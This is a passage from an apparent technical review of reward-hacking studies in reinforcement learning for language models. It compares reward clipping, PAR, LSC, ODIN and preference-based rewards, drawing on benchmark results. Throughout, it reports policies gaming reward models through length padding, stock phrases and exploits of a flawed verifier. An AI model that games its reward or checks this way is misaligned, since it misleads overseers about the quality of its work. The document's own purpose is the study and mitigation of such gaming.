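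Reward hacking without a critic also occurs in larger models than those in the clipping studies. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. They used a GRPO variant without the division and did not clip the reward model's scores. Those scores rose throughout 200 training steps, but performance fell from a peak of 3.69 to a final 3.37 on a benchmark of mental-health support conversations, and from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8 on a creative-writing benchmark. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

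Their own method adds information instead of reshaping the score. Every five steps, a second language model looks for habits that the reward model seems to reward and writes penalties for them. A judge model then subtracts 0.5 points for each penalised habit in a response. The final benchmark scores were 3.80 and 60.5, both higher than the best scores from training on the reward model alone.

Clipping rewards at a constant ceiling might not have separated the better and worse policies in the counselling runs, because their average proxy rewards were almost the same. Late in those runs, the average reward-model score was 1.00 without penalties and 0.92 with them, while the benchmark averages were 3.39 and 3.84. The gap in proxy reward was wider in creative writing, at 12.19 against 10.93, so a ceiling might have been more effective there, but Baldo and colleagues did not test one.

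A bounded reward can also fail badly without a critic. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes small GRPO runs with a flawed verifier, which accepts or rejects each answer. In the main experiment, the verifier accepted 69.5% of the starting model's answers, although only 30.5% were correct. After 320 sampled responses per run, it accepted 99.4%, although only 2.2% were correct. All five seeds showed the same pattern. The starting model already produced many wrong answers that passed the check, so the policy did not have to learn the exploit from scratch.

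Given these results, the missing critic does not fully explain why Fu and colleagues' GRPO runs were stable. Removing the critic may still prevent some of the worst PPO collapses. The losses on AlpacaFarm and on Baldo and colleagues' benchmarks were much smaller than the near-total loss under raw-score PPO, though the experiments differ too much to attribute the gap to the algorithm.

Dividing by the group's deviation may also matter. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three algorithms without a critic on models that process images and text, using a deliberately exploitable reward. At both 2 and 8 billion parameters, GRPO resisted hacking much better than RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others and does not divide by the deviation. The paper attributes this to normalization diluting extreme rewards. But normalization alone doesn't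 account for the results, because DAPO, a GRPO descendant that also divides by the deviation, did about as badly as RLOO at 2 billion parameters. At 8 billion, DAPO had the lowest hacking rate of the three, though it was still 45.5%.

### Clipped rewards in later experiments

In their main PPO experiment, Fu and colleagues compared raw scores with eight remedies, including the running clip and PAR. At the end of training, PAR ranked first and the running clip near the bottom. No one appears to have independently repeated this comparison. There also appears to be no later experiment that compares clipped and unclipped versions of the same learned reward using a gold reward model.

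*ConfClip* (2025) contains the closest direct test of reward clipping. It weights the reward for a right or wrong answer by the model's confidence in that answer, then clips the result. The experiment used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that applies ratio clipping to whole responses instead of single tokens. Without the reward clip, training collapsed within a few steps and the model produced only incorrect answers. Its confidence in those answers was several orders of magnitude lower than under ordinary GSPO. With the clip, confidence stayed close to the level seen under ordinary GSPO.

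According to the paper, a model can reduce the penalty for a wrong answer by giving it low confidence. Suppose the penalty is 1 point multiplied by the model's confidence in the answer. Lowering the confidence from 0.5 to 0.001 then cuts the penalty from 0.5 points to 0.001 without improving the answer. A clip that sets a minimum penalty prevents this. The result shows that reward clipping can prevent a collapse in training without a critic, but the clip fixed a weakness that confidence weighting had created. The result neither confirms nor contradicts the ranking for learned reward models, whose scores don't shrink in this way.

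Researchers developing other remedies have mostly left reshaped rewards out of their comparisons. For example, in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a version of PPO that penalises changes in the size of the signals passing through the model's last layer. They compared it with eight other remedies, including KL and length penalties, reward-model ensembles and ODIN, but their main comparison had no clipped or sigmoid reward.

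Miao and colleagues' results do bear indirectly on another part of Fu and colleagues' ranking, in which PPO with ODIN's reward model ended with a win rate of 0%. They trained Llama 3 8B and had GPT-4 compare their method's responses with each alternative's. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, their method won 76% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 7%. Against ODIN, it won 61% and lost 11%. On the harmlessness prompts, it won 78% and lost 10% against ordinary PPO, and won 44% and lost 22% against ODIN. ODIN did better against their method than ordinary PPO did on both sets of prompts, and showed no sign of a total collapse. The base model, data and training settings all differ from Fu and colleagues', so ODIN's failure there doesn't establish that it fails in general.

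### Rewards from pairwise preferences

PAR derives a preference from two separate scores. A model that reads two outputs together and picks the better one can also provide a bounded reward. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025; not the group that introduced LSC) uses this approach for text-to-image generation. For each prompt, a preference model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. GRPO then normalises these win rates as usual.

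They wanted to address the amplification seen in the sigmoid example. Ordinary reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar images, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation s of those scores turns small differences into large advantages. They show that the gradient's size is proportional to 1/s. In their experiments with ordinary scores, training with one reward model pushed the images towards an unnaturally dark style and training with another pushed them towards oversaturated colours, while the scores kept rising. They also argue that clipping the normalised advantages would only make the updates smaller, and the policy would still be trained on unreliable score differences.

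This account and the claim that normalization dilutes extreme rewards can both be true, because dividing by s, the group's standard deviation, shrinks reward differences when s is above 1 and enlarges them when s is below 1.

Win rates don't remove the amplification by themselves. If the preference model ranks five images consistently, their win rates are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, whether the images differ greatly or hardly at all. The normalised advantages then run from −1.41 to 1.41. Scores of 6.00, 6.01, 6.02, 6.03 and 6.04, or any other five evenly spaced scores, give the same advantages. Any improvement over evenly spaced scores must therefore come from more accurate comparisons. Win rates have a further benefit when the scores are uneven, because they stop one extreme score from dominating the group.

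Wang, Li and colleagues report less reward hacking and an overall gain of 5.84% on a 600-prompt benchmark they designed. This supports preference rewards for images, but it doesn't test PAR, because the reward comes from a different kind of model and each image is compared with other images from the current policy rather than with a fixed reference.

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B-Base, a 32-billion-parameter model, to write creatively. Their baseline used GRPO with scores from an ordinary reward model. They note that writing models trained this way often append long explanations of how well the response meets the user's request, even when it doesn't.

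Their alternative uses a language model that reads two responses, writes a critique and gives each a score from 0 to 10. For each prompt, the training algorithm picks one response at random from the current group as a temporary reference. Each other response gets an advantage of 1 if it beats the reference in every vote and −1 otherwise. The algorithm doesn't divide the advantages by a deviation, so the margin between two scores doesn't affect the update.

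Unlike PAR, *Writing-Zero* uses a reference that improves along with the policy. PAR compares responses with those of the starting model, so its reward approaches 1 for almost every response as the policy improves. In *Writing-Zero*, there are always winners and losers to learn from. This keeps the training signal from fading at high scores, but it also means that optimization pressure continues indefinitely. If all the responses in a group are hacked, the algorithm still reinforces those that the critic model prefers.

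Jia and colleagues used a separate reward model to track training and report that their method improved more consistently than the baseline and resisted reward hacking better. But they changed the reward model and the reinforcement-learning algorithm together, so the gain could come from the critiques, the bounded advantage or the moving reference. A run with the ordinary reward model and a reward of 1 or −1, depending on whether the response beats the same temporary reference, would isolate the contribution of the critiques.

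## Where the studies agree, where they conflict, and why

Clipping appears to help in two of the studies and fail in a third. Chen and colleagues got better policies with a well-chosen threshold, and Gao and colleagues prevented a collapse by clipping step scores. But the policy Fu and colleagues trained on clipped rewards finished with a length-controlled win rate of 0%. The table compares these three studies with the two that reshaped rewards without clipping.

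| | Chen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy model | Vicuna-7B | PaLM-2-XXS | Llama 7B, Mistral-7B | Six Qwen models, 1.5B and 7B | Gemma2-2B |
| Algorithm | PPO, ReMax | PPO, best-of-k | PPO | PPO | PPO, GRPO |
| Form of clipping | Symmetric fixed clip | None | None | Per-step upper limit at zero | Running clip; one-sided ceiling in a side experiment |
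| Main comparisons | No clip, length penalty, ODIN | Raw, centering alone, log-sigmoid alone, LSC | Raw, centered | Answer check alone, raw and normalized step scores, Delta | Raw and eight remedies, including ODIN, LSC and PAR |
| Measure of the real goal | GPT-4, small student study | Larger reward model, PaLM 2 judge | GPT-4, people, two reward models | Answer check | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Length result | Higher win score near 220 tokens with a suitable clip | Not reported; fewer lists with LSC | Not reported | Raw step scores lengthened solutions | Length more than tripled with the running clip |
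| Collapse | None reported | None reported | None reported | Raw and normalized step scores | Raw scores, running clip, ODIN and two others |
| Repeated seeds | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

A single run can't show how often a method collapses, which requires repeated runs with different seeds. Fu and colleagues come closest to a repeat by running their comparison on a second dataset, Anthropic's helpfulness conversations. On both datasets, PAR kept a high win rate through one pass over the prompts.

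### Four operations called clipping

The three clipping studies used four different operations:

| Operation | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric fixed clip (Chen and colleagues) | Constant | Better policies at a suitable threshold; c = 1 hindered learning |
| One-sided ceiling (Fu and colleagues) | Constant | Less reward hacking over two passes |
| Running clip (Fu and colleagues) | Follows recent scores | Collapse within one pass |
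| Per-step upper limit at zero (Gao and colleagues) | Constant | No collapse; accuracy close to that of answer checks alone |

Most of the conflict disappears when the clipping results are grouped by whether the upper limit was constant. Every clip with a constant upper limit helped at some threshold, and the only clip that failed had a limit that rose with the scores. Fu and colleagues tested both kinds on the same model, so differences between laboratories can't explain why only the constant limit helped.

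Their evidence for the ceiling is weaker, though. They plotted runs with ceilings of 5, lower and higher beside runs with stronger KL penalties, and saw less hacking as they lowered the ceiling. But they left the ceiling out of their main comparison and gave no benchmark score for it, so we can't tell whether it would have matched PAR or fallen well short.

Min–max rescaling also uses limits that move with the scores, yet it finished one pass with a win rate of 67%, so a moving limit doesn't fully explain why the running clip failed. Its win rate did fall during a second pass. Shrinking the rewards may have helped in the first pass by making the KL penalty relatively stronger.

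Liu and colleagues summarize Fu and colleagues' work as showing that bounded, properly centered rewards curb hacking. Results with the fixed clip and the ceiling suggest that a bound can help without centering, and that the upper limit matters more than the lower one, since the ceiling has no lower limit. No experiment tested this directly by adding a lower limit to a ceiling. Chen and colleagues always moved both limits together, so their results can't separate the benefit of capping very high scores from the harm of ignoring differences between very poor responses.

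Gao and colleagues' result is somewhat different from the others because their clip stops a policy from collecting more reward by adding steps, a problem that doesn't arise when the reward model scores a response only once. The result supports limiting the total reward, but it provides little evidence about where to clip a single score for a whole response.

### Better policies or safer training?

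A narrower disagreement remains. Chen and colleagues found that a suitable threshold raised the best win scores near the starting model's length, so clipping seemed to produce better policies. Fu and colleagues found no clear improvement in peak quality from any remedy. They saved ten checkpoints per run and tested both the last one and the one with the highest win rate on their test prompts. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate set of instructions:

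| Reward | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint | Response length at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.10% | 70.48% | 2,008 |
| Running clip | 0.00% | 70.55% | 3,096 |
| ODIN | 0.00% | 68.96% | 3,672 |
| Min–max | 66.98% | 68.95% | 1,159 |
| LSC | 47.56% | 72.24% | 1,556 |
| PAR | 70.81% | 69.43% | 1,207 |

The starting model's responses averaged 899 on the same length scale. Fu and colleagues don't say whether the unit is tokens or characters, so these lengths can't be compared with Chen and colleagues' token counts.

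At the best checkpoint, the running clip scored about a point higher than PAR. That lead means little, because PAR's "best" checkpoint scored 1.4 points lower on this benchmark than its last one. PAR's advantage was that its policy stayed good until the end, so a developer could stop training at almost any point. This matters much less to a developer who tests every checkpoint with a reliable judge.

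The two findings on peak quality can both be true, because Fu and colleagues report peak scores for the running clip but not the fixed ceiling. Some of Chen and colleagues' gain could also come from choosing the better of two thresholds after seeing the scores.

The results for LSC also conflict. Wang and colleagues found that it beat raw scores at every KL distance. In Fu and colleagues' run, it had the highest peak of the nine methods but ended slightly below the starting model. Fu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.005, a quarter of the smallest value that Wang and colleagues tried with LSC, though the reward models' scales may differ. LSC seems to train good policies when something else limits how far they drift from the starting model, but to protect less well than PAR against reward hacking when nothing does.

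### How reliable are the judges?

Gao and colleagues had the most objective measure, because a program can compare a final answer with the correct one. Padding and a confident tone can't raise the score, but a correct answer reached through bad reasoning can still count as correct. Fu and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work that researchers have observed this in models solving math problems.

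Among the dialogue studies, which needed a judge, Shen and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison between a judge and people. GPT-4 failed to choose a consistent winner between the contrastive policy and ordinary PPO in 49% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, so human raters decided those pairs.

On the harmlessness prompts, people broke GPT-4's ties in 14.7% of all comparisons, choosing the contrastive policy in 10.7% and PPO in 4.0%. On the PKU safety prompts, the split was about 12 to 13, so people had no clear preference in the comparisons GPT-4 had called ties.

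Human judgments reduced the contrastive policy's lead most on Reddit summaries, when it was compared with the starting model. GPT-4 gave the policy 61% wins and 3% losses. People decided another 29% of the comparisons, all in favor of the starting model. This cut the policy's lead from 58 percentage points under GPT-4 alone to 29.

Shen and colleagues kept GPT-4's verdict whenever it was the same in both presentation orders, so these figures can't measure how often people disagree with GPT-4 in those cases. Part of the agreement they report between GPT-4 and people therefore comes from counting the same verdicts twice.

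The 2026 version of Fu and colleagues' paper gives more recent evidence on length. Pan and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, still list length and position among the biases that lead to reward hacking, and a judging language model can have both. Fu and colleagues report ordinary win rates beside length-controlled ones, and the difference estimates how much longer answers benefited. The comparison below adds WARM, a method that averages the weights of five reward models:

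| Method | Response length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | 1,073 | 63.17% | 60.67% | 2.50 |
| Min–max | 1,159 | 70.93% | 66.98% | 3.95 |
| PAR | 1,207 | 75.37% | 70.81% | 4.56 |
| LSC | 1,556 | 53.79% | 47.56% | 6.23 |

Among these four, the correction grows with length. For LSC, it changes the result from slightly better than the starting model to slightly worse. The correction is a statistical estimate based on the same judge's decisions, so it can also remove credit for extra text that people would have found useful.

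The instructions to the judges also differed. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to consider the level of detail, but told their student raters to consider "Efficiency and Brevity". Fu and colleagues' prompt asked for concise answers with enough detail and warned against judging by length alone. These differences could partly explain why a policy does better in one study than in another. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing policies at similar lengths, which the others didn't do.

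None of this casts much doubt on the collapses. The policy trained with the running clip wrote responses more than three times as long as the starting model's, yet it won no comparisons judged by DeepSeek-V3. Its MT-Bench score also fell from 4.56 to 1.26. Length bias evidently doesn't lead this judge to favor very bad text, but the judge is much less reliable for comparing two working methods that differ by a few points.

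### What a gold reward would add

A comparison with a gold reward would make those smaller differences easier to measure. If the gold model also labelled the proxies' training pairs, researchers could plot quality against KL distance for a fixed clip, a ceiling, a running clip and PAR, using several seeds for each method.

That plot would show whether a ceiling raises the peak, delays the decline or only slows training. It would also show what share of the high scores that a ceiling removes are errors. A policy's win rate under a judge can rise because the policy improved or because it learned something that both the reward model and the judge overrate. With a gold reward, the experimenters know exactly which preferences the proxy was meant to learn.

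Wang and colleagues came closest to a gold-model experiment with their T5-XXL evaluator, but it didn't label the pairs used to train the proxy reward models. Chen and colleagues had a fair reason to stay with real human preferences, because a gold model that gives long answers higher scores would count padding as improvement. The experiment would therefore still need human ratings, preferably on responses of similar length.

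### Why ODIN won one comparison and collapsed in another

In Chen and colleagues' study, policies trained on ODIN's quality score beat those trained on an ordinary reward model, even when the latter used reward clipping and length penalties. But the ODIN policy in Fu and colleagues' study finished with a win rate of 0% and the longest responses of any method, though its reward model was meant to ignore length.

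Checkpoint choice explains much of this disagreement. Chen and colleagues compared only the best results from many runs, which would exclude a run that collapsed. Fu and colleagues' main table uses the last checkpoint of one run. At its best checkpoint, ODIN reached 68.96%, close to the other methods, and had the highest MT-Bench score of the nine methods, 5.06.

A smaller conflict survives, because ODIN was clearly ahead in one study and level with the rest in the other. The training setups differed in several ways:

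| Setting | Chen and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Vicuna-7B | Gemma2-2B |
| Reward-model training | 22,065 pairs, three passes | About 33,000 pairs, one pass |
| Responses used to train the policy | About 22,500 | About 33,000 |
| Policy learning rate | 5e-7 to 2e-6 | 3e-7 |
| Critic learning rate | Same as the policy's | 5e-6 |
| KL coefficient | 0.0025 to 0.02 | 0.005 |
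| Longest response allowed in PPO | 512 tokens | Not reported |
| Correlation of quality score with length | −0.03 | Not reported |

The KL coefficient and the policy's learning rate are unlikely to explain the conflicting results on their own. Fu and colleagues' KL coefficient is within the range that Chen and colleagues tried, and their learning rate is lower than any in Chen and colleagues' range. But Fu and colleagues trained on nearly 50% more responses, which gave the policy more training in which to exploit flaws in the reward. Their critic's learning rate was also about 17 times the policy's, while Chen and colleagues used one rate for both. The 512-token cap would have stopped a runaway increase in length before it became as extreme.

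The reward model is the easiest possible cause to test. Fu and colleagues say they followed ODIN's training loss, but they don't give the weights on its extra terms or mention the normalization that keeps the quality output from shrinking to zero. Without that normalization, the ranking of the pairs could depend mostly on the length output. Reinforcement learning discards the length output, so the policy would then be trained on a weakened quality output.

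Anyone with Fu and colleagues' reward model could measure the quality score's accuracy and its correlation with length in a few minutes, without training a new policy. Their code is public, so a reader can also check it for the normalization and the loss weights. If the quality score turned out to be accurate and unrelated to length, the next step would be to repeat the run with new seeds, then with the 512-token cap. Testing the effect of the base model would take more work, since each model needs its own reward model and tuning. Miao and colleagues' results with Llama 3 8B, where ODIN held up better than ordinary PPO, give some reason to expect that the collapse won't happen with every base model.

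The two groups could also both be right. ODIN changes which responses score highly but does not limit the score. Once a policy finds another feature that the quality output scores too highly, it can keep gaining reward, and the critic must fit larger values. Chen and colleagues conclude that ODIN removes the need for clipping to prevent length increases. Fu and colleagues describe PAR as compatible with better reward-model training, but they report no run that applies PAR or a ceiling to ODIN's score. Such a run would test whether the two remedies solve different parts of the problem.

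### Unequal tuning

Chen and colleagues were much more likely than Fu and colleagues to find settings where clipping works well. Two-thirds of the 324 combinations in their PPO grid used a clip, and the grid also varied the KL coefficient, learning rate and other settings. Fu and colleagues report only one width for the running clip (one standard deviation on either side of the mean) and one set of PPO settings.

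Fu and colleagues chose PAR after trying at least six bounded curves, including steeper sigmoids, a polynomial and tanh. They also compared centered with uncentered versions and varied the number of reference responses. They plotted these trials on the same test prompts as the main training curves, so their choice of curve may partly reflect luck on those prompts. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench use different prompts, so results on those benchmarks are less likely to reflect that luck.

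Tuning only the proposed method favours it because the search finds settings that suit it, while the untuned baseline may be far from its own best settings. The search also selects scores that are high by chance. Suppose two clipping thresholds are equally good and each measured score has an independent error of 5 points, roughly the standard error of Chen and colleagues' win scores. Reporting the higher score then overstates performance by about 2.8 points on average. With ten equally good settings, the average overstatement is about 7.7 points.

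The shared PPO settings in Fu and colleagues' comparison probably matter more than this kind of luck. The researchers tuned these settings "to ensure continuous growth in the proxy reward". This is useful for studying hacking because it pushes policies towards high scores quickly, but it puts any method without a lasting bound at a disadvantage. When Fu and colleagues raised the KL coefficient to 0.1 in a separate experiment, the policy had a higher win rate and a lower proxy reward. A developer training on raw scores would make that adjustment after seeing the first run fail.

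Changing the width of the running clip might not have prevented its poor result, since even a narrow window can move up with the scores. Choosing when to stop training would have prevented it, because the 71-point gap between PAR and the running clip disappears when every method is judged at its best checkpoint. Picking the best checkpoint is a simple form of tuning that treats all the methods equally.

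In Chen and colleagues' main result, by contrast, the ordinary reward model had the larger tuning budget. They chose among three learning rates for both kinds of reward model and set both of ODIN's extra loss weights to 1 without much tuning. ODIN still won, so extra tuning can't easily explain its lead.

Wang and colleagues also tuned their raw-score baseline carefully. Gao and colleagues tried five batch settings with the answer check alone, but tested the raw step scores at only one weight. In their padded example, the step scores added up to about 141 points, while a correct answer earned 5. At one-hundredth of that weight, the step scores would have added up to about 1.4. The policy would still have gained by padding, but much less than by solving the problem, and the collapse might have come later or not at all.
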